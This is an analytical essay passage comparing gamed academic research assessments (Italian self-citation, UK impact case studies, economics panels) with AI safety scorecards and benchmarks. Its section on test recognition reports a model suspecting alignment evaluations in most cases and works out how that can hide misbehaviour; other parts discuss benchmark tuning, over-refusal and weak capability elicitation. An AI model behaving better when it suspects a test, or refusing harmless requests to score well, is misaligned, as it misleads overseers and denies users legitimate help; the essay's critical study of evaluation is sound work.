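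Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 Italian professors in fields with citation thresholds and compared how often they cited their own papers in 2008–2012 and 2013–2017. The average rose from 1.74 self-citations per publication to 2.00. Some of that rise had innocent causes, such as professors having more past papers to cite. After allowing for these, they still found an increase of 9.5 per cent.

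The increase was largest among the people with the most to gain.

| Position after the first round of accreditation | Increase in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without accreditation | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors with accreditation | 4.2% |
| Associate professors with accreditation | 3.3% |

This pattern is good evidence that the incentive mattered, though it has some weaknesses. Full professors had no promotion to seek, yet their self-citation rate rose by almost a tenth. This may be partly because they had to pass thresholds of their own to sit on the committees. The professors without accreditation had cited themselves less than the others before 2013. Low self-citation may have helped keep them below the thresholds, and some of their later increase could be a return to normal.

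Without the statistical adjustments, only 22 of the 14,259 professors showed an exceptionally large increase, and 41 per cent showed none. Small increases by many people are in one way less harmful than large ones by a few, because thresholds based on the median rise along with everyone's figures. But the higher thresholds put professors who didn't join in at a disadvantage.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023) returned to the question with better data in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*. They acknowledge a flaw in the earlier study, which counted all citations up to 2016 and so gave papers from 2000 seventeen years to collect them but papers from 2016 only one. Self-citations tend to arrive early, so this inflated the self-citation share of recent papers. When they counted citations over two years for every paper, the share of self-citations fell over time in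 most countries.

The flaw affected every country, so it explains why inwardness seemed to rise across the G10 but not why it rose so much more in Italy. With the two-year window, Italy was still the only G10 country with an unusual trend. The same was true on a narrower measure that counted only authors citing themselves, which answers the objection about foreign co-authors. By 2019 Italy had the highest share in the G10 on that measure.

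Two studies found an increase in Italy after the rules changed. Abramo and colleagues used individual data with good controls but did not compare Italy with other countries. Baccini and Petrovich did, though with few controls. Together, the studies are strong evidence that the increase was real and that the rules caused at least part of it.

Researchers who know that committees will count their citations may take more care to credit their earlier work, and none of these studies can separate that from gaming. The evidence for citation clubs is also thin. If clubs had spread, the gap between Italy's broad and narrow measures should have widened, but it stayed about the same.

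Baccini and Petrovich found unusual trends in 11 other countries, including Indonesia, Russia and Egypt, all of which had begun to reward researchers for publications or citations. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citations to evaluate universities and showed nothing unusual. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that the difference depends on how directly the indicator affects a researcher's own pay and career. This is plausible, but they looked for explanations after seeing which countries stood out, and they don't claim to have proved a cause.

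### Which model gets the score

The Future of Life Institute's grade for current harms includes four public sets of safety benchmarks. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, including ones for jailbreak resistance and social bias. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, sends a model 5,694 requests it should refuse and counts the refusals. TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on topics such as truthfulness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, averages six tests of traits such as honesty under pressure, and a lower average is better.

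| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | none | none | none | none |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
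| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The institute collected these scores itself in May 2026, so companies couldn't submit only their best results. But a company decides which of its models outsiders can use. The institute's report opens with Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, yet the safety scores are for the less capable Opus 4.7. Anthropic had good reasons to restrict Mythos that were unrelated to its grade, but the scores still leave out the model that worried people most, much as a department's average before 2021 left out the staff it hadn't submitted.

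Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the four benchmarks, so Meta's D- for current harms must rest on other evidence. Model versions also differ within a single grade. The benchmark results are for Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1, while the watermarking and privacy entries are for Grok 4.2 and GLM-5.

Missing results can change an average, just as missing staff did. Gemini's score of 0.87 on HELM Safety is an average of four tests, whereas the other models' scores cover five. Gemini scored zero on the fifth test, which measures social bias. With the zero included, its average would be 0.70, and it would fall from joint fourth to seventh of the eight models. Leaving out the zero is defensible, because even random guessing should score well above zero, so the model probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. However, a reader who sees only the average can't tell that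 a test was left out.

The published AIR-Bench average for Google's Gemini, 0.77, is lower than all four of the category scores behind it, so it appears to be a mistake that understates Gemini's result. Alibaba's Qwen has no result on one of the six CAIS tests, in which other people try to trick an AI agent into misbehaving. Most models did badly on that test, so Qwen's average is probably too high.

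A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and doesn't measure safety. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. There is no good evidence that any company has done this with the safety benchmarks in the index, but the same arithmetic would apply.

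### Tuning, and scores that rise by themselves

Developers can read most public benchmarks and train a model to do well on them. At best this makes the model safer in general, and at worst it teaches the model little beyond how to handle the kind of question in the test.

A developer could raise a model's AIR-Bench score simply by training it to refuse more. The benchmark contains only requests that should be refused, so a useless model that refused everything would get full marks. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight models, at 0.94. It also had by far the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model is still helpful when a harmless request merely sounds dangerous. Those two results are consistent with a model that refuses too readily. But GLM 5.1 also seems to have refused almost none of the hazardous virology questions in the CAIS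 collection, which are some of the most dangerous it was asked. It scored 98.4 on them, where zero would be perfect.

Qwen's results are similarly split. It came first on HELM Safety and scored well on XSTest, so it wasn't refusing everything, yet it scored 99.5 on the virology questions. Tuning for the better-known tests could produce these results, but so could an honest failure to think about virology, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. No company in the index has admitted to tuning for these benchmarks, and the institute doesn't accuse any of them of it.

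A safety score can also rise without any effort to raise it. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that many of the benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could then release a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway, and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing". Similarly, a university's citations can rise because researchers everywhere are citing more papers.

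Their models are now old, and the people who build benchmarks have responded. The Center for AI Safety, where several of them worked, chose the tests in its collection partly because scores on them don't simply rise with general ability. One of these tests, MASK, measures whether a model under pressure will state something it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models knew more facts but were no more honest.

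A company can't assume that a more capable model will get a better MASK score. In the 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most capable models in the index, scored 53.8 on MASK, where lower is better, while GLM 5.1 scored 15.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 9.9. But companies could still train their models to do well on MASK, as they could for any public test.

The Future of Life Institute tells readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum, and one of its reviewers considered passing the benchmarks "basic functionality". The reviewers also marked companies down for harm to real users even when their models scored well. OpenAI had some of the best benchmark results but received only a C for current harms, partly because of lawsuits over suicides. A company that tuned only for the benchmarks would therefore gain less than one would expect from its scores.

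### Test conditions

A company wants its model to do well on the benchmarks above. When it tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a weak result is more convenient, because a strong one may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. The company can get a weak result by testing half-heartedly.

Testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation". They may give the model better tools or use a version trained not to refuse. The institute grades companies on how openly they describe this work. Its reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with structured elicitation and called xAI's weak. A reader who saw only that two models had "failed" to help with a weapon couldn't tell whether both lacked the ability or one company had barely tried to elicit it. British universities had no comparable way to benefit from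 a weak result, since a department always wanted its work to look as good as possible.

OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The results could still inform a decision about public release, but they came too late to address the risks of that earlier use. The reviewers also noted that some developers pay their outside testers, and that hardly any have an independent party check their own evaluations. These practices give companies room to choose convenient test conditions in ways outsiders would find hard to notice, though they don't establish that any particular test was too easy.

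### When the model recognises the test

Unlike an article submitted for research assessment, an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. The closest familiar case is probably Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it.

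The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, for instance by staying within the limits of a task.

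To consider the possibility is not to be sure of it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. The 96 per cent is therefore not a rate of cheating. But it makes good results much harder to interpret. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the test cases, the testers will measure:

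(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 20%) = 1.8%

If it has the same suspicion in only 5 per cent of ordinary use, the real rate will be:

(0.05 × 1%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 19.1%

These rates are invented, and the true gap could be zero. The test could even make a model look less safe than it is, if the model behaved worse because it thought the situation was fictional and nobody could get hurt. Its results give little information about which of these is true. In 500 test cases, a model that is suspicious 96 per cent of the time would be unsuspecting in only about 20. If it behaved perfectly in all 20, its true failure rate when unsuspecting could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

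More test cases of the same kind would help only slowly, since nearly all of them would raise the same suspicion. Averaging several benchmarks would not solve the problem either, because the model may recognise all of them. The Future of Life Institute's July scores are for earlier models, and it is unknown how much recognition affected them. But if newer models recognise tests this often, a rise in their safety scores could come from better behaviour, better recognition or both.

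In this case, the testers at least knew about the model's suspicion. A developer that expected raters to mark a model down for voicing such suspicion would have a reason to discourage it. The published results might then look better, but outsiders would lose one of the few signs that the scores need further checking.

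## Documents written to satisfy assessors

Raters can run some benchmarks on an AI model themselves, but for most other indicators they read documents, such as safety frameworks, model cards and survey answers. So a company's score depends on both what it does and how much of that it writes down.

Suppose a rater looks for 100 safety practices. One company follows 60 of them but has described only 30 in public. Another follows 40 and has described 36. The second company scores higher, 36 to 30, although it follows fewer of the practices. If the first company hired someone to write up another 24 of its existing practices, its score would rise to 54 without any change in how it handles risk.

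British universities have faced this problem since 2014, when the REF began to grade written accounts of what research had achieved outside academia.

### Impact case studies

An impact case study could run to four pages in 2014 and five in 2021. It has a summary, a description of the research, references, an account of the impact and a list of supporting sources. The research has to reach two-star quality, but beyond that only the impact should count. Panel members usually haven't seen the impact themselves, so they depend on a description written by people who want a high grade.

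A department has good reason to spend money on writing its case studies. Raising one from three stars to four would be worth about £82,500 a year, on Collett's figures for medicine, science and engineering, which is probably more than a full-time writer costs.

*Writing impact case studies* (Reichard, Reed and colleagues, 2020) reports that many universities invested heavily in help with writing, including dedicated staff and consultants. Cardiff University ran a mock exercise in which its own reviewers graded its case studies before submission. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe studied that exercise and concluded that the highest scores went to the case studies that "best sold impact". The real panels may have judged differently, but a member of one 2014 panel told other researchers that impact was "literally so many words of persuasive narrative".

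### Better writing or better impact?

Reichard and colleagues compared case studies that received four stars in 2014 with others that received one or two. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual case studies, so they looked for departments where the grades could be worked out from the published results, for instance because every case study had received the same one. They used software to compare the wording of 124 high-scoring and 93 low-scoring case studies. They also read 175 case studies, most of them from the same set, and judged the content.

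| Feature of the case study | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Identified who benefited, with evidence | 84% | 32% |
| Clearly linked the research to the impact | 97% | 50% |
| Had generally good supporting evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Used adjectives inappropriately | 20% | 38% |

The high-scoring case studies were more specific. They more often contained phrases such as "in the US", "cited in" and "to the House of Commons", while the weaker ones had "international", "policy and practice" and "has been disseminated". They also explained causes and effects more clearly and expressed less uncertainty than academics usually do. The reduced uncertainty is a little worrying, because it is often hard to know how much a piece of research contributed to a new law or policy. Reichard and colleagues note that the successful case studies often simplified this connection.

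High-scoring case studies were only slightly more readable than low-scoring ones. They averaged 30.9 on the Flesch scale, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences, while low-scoring ones averaged 27.5. A writer could close that gap by cutting about three words from the average sentence. Both groups were hard to read. In medicine and the life sciences, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

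These results could mean that panels reward good writing, or that a strong impact is easier to write about. A department can only write "cited in the guideline" if a guideline cites its work. The widest gap in the table is in supporting evidence, and some of the weak case studies had problems that editing could not fix. One claimed billions of pounds of economic benefits worldwide, which an unnamed evaluator had calculated by an undisclosed method. Another credited the research with a company's product because the product resembled the researchers' prototype.

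Professional help can improve the evidence as well as the prose. An experienced adviser knows which claims a panel is likely to doubt, and can ask a hospital or ministry for a supporting letter before the deadline. Without an adviser, a department that had just as much impact may fail to prove it.

Reichard and colleagues don't claim that the writing caused the grades, and their data couldn't show that it did. The people judging the case studies seem to have known which ones had scored well, since their instructions asked what might account for the high or low score. That could have widened the gaps in the table. Most of the high-scoring case studies also came from departments where every case study got four stars, and those departments may have had both better impact and better help.

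The comparison also leaves out three-star case studies. The gap between one star and four is so large that impact and evidence probably explain most of it. Writing is more likely to make the difference between three stars and four, where a lot of money is at stake, but the study has no data on that.

Two members of the team benefit commercially if universities believe that writing matters. Reed runs a company that trains researchers in impact, and Reichard offers paid reviews of case studies. In a post for LSE, the team warned academics that even a world expert on a subject may not know how to write a good case study. But they also published their findings for free, partly to help universities that can't afford consultants.

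### Effort and transparency scores

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues conclude that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points out of 100, while the six whose reports the index team compiled averaged about 25.

Companies that wrote their own reports could release information that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as an organisation chart. This mattered most for the items on data, computing power and other inputs. On 59 per cent of those items, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

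These companies may also have been more open already. To check, Wan and colleagues looked at six items that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as a change log, which the team would have found without help. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of these points on average and the others earned 3.5, a difference that looks modest next to the overall gap. All 13 companies earned the points for a change log and for terms of use, so the comparison depends on the other four items, where the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. Existing openness may therefore explain more of the overall gap than the six-item comparison suggests, though four items and 13 companies are very little evidence.

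Anthropic did not write its own report but scored in the mid-forties, higher than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all wrote theirs. It had, however, discussed its draft scores with the team at length. Money alone doesn't seem to be enough for a high score, since Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller than Google and Amazon but scored far higher. The large companies did somewhat better on usage policies and similar documents, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the companies' greater resources.

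Knowing what the assessors want probably helps as well. In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each item. IBM, which came first, followed the format of the examples in almost all of its answers. It may also have had the most to report, so the format may not fully explain its rank.

A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer disclosed that they lacked information about how their customers used their models, and they earned 80 and 100 per cent of the points for usage data. Anthropic, which had published findings from a million conversations, earned 60 per cent. The rule is fair to companies that lack the information, and readers learn where to look next. But a company can earn as many points for carefully explaining a gap as it would have for the missing information.

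Rewarding effort makes sense in an index meant to get information published, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a measure of safety. IBM scored 95 and OpenAI scored 35, but this is not evidence that IBM's models are safer.

### Promises on paper

SaferAI's ratings depend even more on documents. Stelling and colleagues score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could therefore earn credit for defining the level of capability at which it will add safeguards, even if a model could become dangerous before reaching that level. It could also earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

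The scoring scale rewards detail. A framework gets 25 per cent on a criterion it covers with "limited information" and 75 per cent on one it covers with "substantial detail". A company could therefore gain points by describing its process more fully, whether the process was good or poor.

A company could also change "we may" to "we will". The edit requires no immediate action, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may create legal risk for companies and argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. The law therefore gives a company a reason not to promise things it won't do, though less of one if the company expects no enforcement.

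G42 is an awkward case for the method because SaferAI had helped to write its framework, which came third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. The scoring criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, so G42 had help from an organisation that knew unusually well what the graders thought a good framework should contain.

G42 owed its position to risk governance, where it scored 38 per cent, second only to Anthropic. Its average on the other three parts of the assessment was about 20 per cent, which would have put it fifth. Governance is also where an experienced adviser could have made a big difference, because there is so much to copy from other industries.

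SaferAI discloses its role and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check whether the scores were generous. G42 may simply have taken good advice, which is what SaferAI wants companies to do. But readers can't tell from the score whether G42 manages risk better than Meta does or just had a better-informed co-author. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover G42, so they can't compare the result with that index either.

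### When conduct differed from the document

The clearest mismatch involves xAI, which had promised in its framework to share its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear, and give this as an example of what their method misses. They scored only the framework, so xAI could get credit for the promise whether or not it kept it.

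Meta's case is less clear. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously, and gave Meta an average of 4.7 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic, the highest scorer. The institute called Meta's scores reasonable but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise a former employer.

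The agreement was with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. After Meta went to arbitration, an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. A dispute over a memoir is different from punishing an engineer for reporting a dangerous model, so Meta didn't necessarily break its own policy. But an engineer who had followed the case might well hesitate to speak up.

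One of the 29 points in the policy scores was whether a company states that such agreements can't be used to stop people from reporting safety problems. Meta scored zero on it, while Anthropic and Google scored nine. The zero wasn't apparent from Meta's average because the company did well on other points, including full marks for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation.

Much of the evidence for these scores came from the companies themselves. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it answered the institute's survey and averaged 5.6, the second-highest score. DeepSeek published nothing on the subject, didn't answer the survey and got zero. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and also got zero. Either of those two companies may have no policy, or one that nobody outside has seen.

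The institute partly corrects for this by giving its reviewers a separate file on how each company has treated people who raised concerns. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all had average policy scores between 4.7 and 5.7, but their grades for governance and accountability ranged from B to D+. The companies' conduct explains some of that spread, but the grade also covers legal structure, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have benefited from their unusual arrangements.

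Evidence about conduct comes largely from news reports and lawsuits, which cover some companies much more closely than others. Accusations may also be wrong. In one of the Google cases in the file, a judge dismissed all three of the employee's claims.

### What written promises are good for

A written promise at least makes it possible to catch a company breaking it. Critics of xAI could point to a breach because the company had committed to publishing a model card; otherwise they could only have said that publishing one was good practice. The preference for "we will" over "we may" is useful for the same reason, since a company that says it "may" do something breaks no promise by not doing it.

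Preparing a document can also change what a company does. Wan and colleagues say that for the 2024 edition of their index, companies developed internal processes for deciding what to disclose. They are describing their own project's influence and give few details, but they had spent months talking to the employees involved. Their account also fits the Anthropic employee's experience of writing up the company's safeguards.

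Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a way for employees to report AI risks, anonymously if they wish. The index may have had little to do with this, because Meta's description closely follows the wording of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. Still, if Meta follows through, the law will have led first to a company document and then to a phone line or web form that worried engineers can use.

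Companies can also rewrite a document to fit their conduct. xAI's draft framework named specific capability levels that would count as dangerous. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's levels for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. Outsiders noticed because they had kept the draft and could compare it with public test results. A promise about internal practice, such as testing a model before staff begin to use it, would have been much harder for them to check.

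## Convergence on the same topics and methods

When one panel grades every department in a subject, every department has a reason to do the kind of work that panel prefers. The departments can grow more alike without anyone cheating. Panel members may sincerely find familiar methods more convincing, and managers may then hire people who use those methods because they expect the work to score well. AI developers could become more alike in the same way if they all wrote their safety frameworks with the same few scorecards in mind.

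This can be an improvement if weaker institutions copy something that works. It does harm if everyone ends up overlooking the same thing.

### Economics in Britain

Economics is the best-known case, partly because it is so rigidly divided between mainstream economists and "heterodox" ones, who tend to put more weight on psychology, social influences and the instability of financial markets. LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021) calls economics an extreme but not unique case.

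Frederic Lee spent about two decades studying what research assessment did to heterodox economists in Britain. Lee (2007), in *The Research Assessment Exercise, the state and the dominance of mainstream economics*, describes his earlier prediction that departments would favour mainstream economists in hiring and promotion if their rankings depended on the Diamond List, a list of top economics journals, and that heterodox economists would then become rare or disappear.

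Lee, Pham and Gu explain how the process could reinforce itself in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* (2012; published in the Cambridge Journal of Economics in 2013). The Royal Economic Society recommended people for the economics panel with help from the heads of economics departments. Lee and colleagues argue that the society made sure the panel shared its mainstream view of good research. Departments worked out which publications the panel seemed to rate highly, and hired and published to match. Each new round therefore began with departments a little closer to the panel's preferences, and their heads helped choose the next panel.

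Their figures for England show how many universities dropped out of the economics assessment.

| Exercise | Universities with economics students | Submitted to the economics panel | Received research funding for economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 71 | 46 | 42 |
| 1996 | 74 | 38 | 35 |
| 2001 | 70 | 33 | 24 |
| 2008 | 69 | 28 | 28 |

The number of submissions fell by 39 per cent in 16 years, while the number of universities teaching economics hardly changed. The newer universities, mostly former polytechnics, were the most likely to drop out. Twelve of them submitted in 1992 and three in 2008.

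These figures are good evidence that fewer departments competed, but weak evidence that the remaining ones thought alike. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) reports that UK submissions to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014, and that many of the universities that left sent their economists to the business panel instead. Economists can make that move without changing their research topics.

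The grades can't show whether the panel was biased or heterodox work was weaker, because the two sides disagree about what good economics is. Lee had a stake in that dispute as a self-proclaimed heterodox economist, as Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'* points out. But the LSE article, which draws on a separate study of REF 2014, calls that study's findings "fully consistent" with Lee's.

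Lee and colleagues also claim that a profession with one way of thinking is more likely to miss events that don't fit it, such as the 2008 financial crisis. That is plausible, but most American economists missed the crisis too, and the United States has no national research assessment.

### Italian panels and journal lists

Italy's assessment of research from 2004 to 2010 shows how much control a small group can gain over the standard. *Performance-based incentives, research evaluation systems and the trickle-down of bad science*, a published 2018 talk by the economist Alberto Baccini, describes the economics panel. Nine of its 20 members had written papers with other members. Eight members came from outside Italian universities and might have brought some independence, but five of them had written papers with an Italian colleague on the panel. Nine of the 20 had helped to found the same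 small free-market political party. The panel drew up its own ranking of journals, chose the reviewers and in many cases graded papers itself.

Baccini wants to abolish research assessment and picked a striking case. The overlap shows that one group of like-minded people could set the standard for a whole country's economists, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because leading researchers in a specialised field often write papers together.

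A journal ranking can spread a panel's preferences much further than the panel could. Managers don't have time to read every article by every job applicant, but they can check where the articles appeared. Suppose an economist and an agronomist write an excellent article on why farmers reject a new crop, and publish it in a leading agricultural journal. If the economics department's list leaves out that journal, the article may count for less than an average one in a listed economics journal. The economist would then have a reason to choose a more conventional topic next time.

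Baccini cites Rafols and colleagues' view that using journal rankings systematically can suppress interdisciplinary research in this way. Rankings are probably not the only cause, since McNay found that Britain's assessment hindered interdisciplinary work in management studies even though its panels relied on peer review. In 2011 the Australian government changed its assessment rules after finding that institutions were using journal rankings "inappropriately". One danger was that the rankings would discourage research of mainly local value, which international journals seldom want.

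### Educational research

Education researchers write books, chapters and reports for teachers as well as journal articles, and they use many methods. *How does research evaluation impact educational research?* (Marques, Powell and colleagues, 2017) examined all 239 submissions that British education departments made to the 2001, 2008 and 2014 exercises. Journal articles rose from 57 per cent of outputs in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2008 and 77 per cent in 2014.

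Departments were also submitting fewer people, so education researchers may not have been writing many more articles. The table gives estimates of the number of outputs of each kind, assuming that everyone submitted four, the usual maximum.

| Exercise | Staff submitted | Articles as a share of outputs | Articles (estimate) | Books, chapters and other outputs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2,045 | 57% | 4,660 | 3,520 |
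| 2008 | 1,696 | 71% | 4,820 | 1,970 |
| 2014 | 1,442 | 77% | 4,440 | 1,330 |

By these estimates, the number of articles barely changed, while the number of other outputs fell by more than 60 per cent. This is consistent with Marques and colleagues, who report that every kind of output declined except for articles in 2008.

Researchers may have stopped writing books, or departments may have stopped submitting them. Departments submitted 36 per cent of their education staff in 2001 and 25 per cent in 2014, so they could easily have left out people who wrote for teachers. Either way, young researchers would have learned that articles were what counted, though no rule favoured them. The 2008 panel noticed the move away from books and thought people might see it as "encouraged by RAE requirements". Marques and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because academics assumed that panels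 preferred articles and so submitted more of them, which made articles the norm.

Methods changed too. In 2001 the education panel saw little quantitative research and said there was room for more. The 2008 panel welcomed an increase but still wanted more studies that followed people over time. In 2014 the panel reported "significantly more" work based on quantitative data and was especially impressed by the large datasets. These are the panels' impressions, and nobody counted the methods. Another obvious explanation for the change is a national programme that put £43 million into improving educational research between 2001 and 2011, after critics had complained about its quality in the 1990s.

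The evidence for convergence on topics is weaker. Lifelong learning was prominent in 2001 but had faded by 2008, when the panel highlighted other themes, such as citizenship and services for children. The later submissions also contained more applied work, although earlier exercises had favoured basic research.

Some of these changes were probably improvements. Policymakers who want to know whether smaller classes help children need quantitative studies, and Britain seems to have had too few. But a field that produced only such studies would be worse at explaining what happens in those classrooms.

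### What would have happened anyway

Journal articles also became more common in countries such as Germany, which doesn't base universities' core funding on research assessments. A fair test of the REF therefore needs an estimate of what British researchers would have done without it.

Banal-Estañol and colleagues made such an estimate for economics and business. They asked whether REF 2014 had pushed researchers out of economics and into business topics, where many people thought the panel was easier to please. They compared 81 British universities with American ones, using 145,536 articles from 2001 to 2014.

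No single American university makes a good match for, say, Leeds, so they used a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of several universities. Imagine a British university where 30 per cent of the articles were in economics before 2009. One American university had a share of 20 per cent and another had 45 per cent. A mixture with 60 per cent of the weight on the first and 40 per cent on the second has the same share as the British university:

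(0.6 × 20%) + (0.4 × 45%) = 30%

If the two American shares later fall to 15 and 40 per cent, the mixture falls to 25 per cent. A British university that also fell to 25 per cent would have lost five percentage points, but none of that loss would be attributed to the REF.

The actual result was similar. The economics share fell in both Britain and the United States, and the synthetic controls showed no significant effect of the REF. In a simpler comparison from the same study, which adjusted for universities' income and spending, the share fell by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 6.5 in Britain. The 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error.

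The average may hide some losses. Six universities submitted to the economics panel in 2008 but to the business panel in 2014. Their economics share averaged about 6.5 points a year below that of their synthetic controls. That gap was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the result for universities that stayed with the economics panel. The six had received the lowest economics scores in 2008. They may have switched because they already planned to cut back on economics, so the switch did not necessarily cause the decline.

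This is the strongest design of any study here, but it doesn't refute Lee. Banal-Estañol and colleagues estimated only what REF 2014 added to the effects of the earlier exercises, so any narrowing of economics that assessment caused in the 1990s would already be in their baseline. They also counted every article in an economics journal as economics, whether a mainstream or a heterodox economist wrote it. Economics departments could have kept publishing as much economics while the range of ideas shrank.

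Their finding makes it harder to blame assessment for every later trend. Without the American figures, the 6.5-point fall in Britain would have looked like a clear effect of the REF.

### The same few risks

AI companies' safety frameworks address much the same risks. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they assessed monitor two to four areas of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI systems. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four.

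Most companies don't explain why they left other risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. Cohere left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research on them still immature. These reasons are understandable, but a new kind of danger would tend to fail both tests, since nobody would yet have studied it or worked out how to measure it.

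The frameworks are weakest on finding such dangers. No company scored above 10 per cent for a process to identify unknown kinds of risk, and nine scored zero. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies describes a deliberate search.

Meta does somewhat better after a model's release. It describes regular exercises with experts to imagine new threats, and says it could add new areas of risk to its assessments. However, it would add one only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that only made an unfamiliar kind of attack easier might not qualify.

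OpenAI did address unknown risks in an earlier version of its framework. It set up a "dedicated workstream" to look for new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues scored contained no such commitment.

Scorecards are unlikely to have caused this gap. SaferAI gives credit for a search for unknown risks, so a company that cared only about its score would have promised one. The economists in Lee's account, by contrast, left out work that the panel didn't reward.

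### Common origins

The companies had several reasons to write similar frameworks before any rater scored them. All twelve had made the same promise at the 2024 Seoul summit, and most could copy existing frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Many also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published an account of what frameworks usually contain. And they were all thinking about the same technology, so some of the overlap may exist because the frameworks cover the most serious risks anyone has identified.

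The Seoul promise seems to have mattered more than the threat of a bad grade. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign it, and neither had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. But the promise was not enough by itself, because six companies signed it and still published no framework.

A scorecard could make companies' frameworks more alike. SaferAI publishes specific suggestions for improvement as well as scores, and a company's lawyers could quickly copy wording that scored well for a rival. The EU's Code of Practice has its own criteria for frameworks and gives companies a stronger reason to copy. There is no good evidence yet that either the scorecard or the Code has made frameworks more alike.

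The companies' frameworks have converged far more on which risks to discuss than on what to do about them. Scores for protecting models from theft ranged from zero for xAI and Naver to 74 per cent for Amazon, which describes its security over nearly three pages.

### Five companies in the middle

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a different kind of similarity, in that five of the largest companies rank in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies try to avoid low ranks but don't seek high ones.

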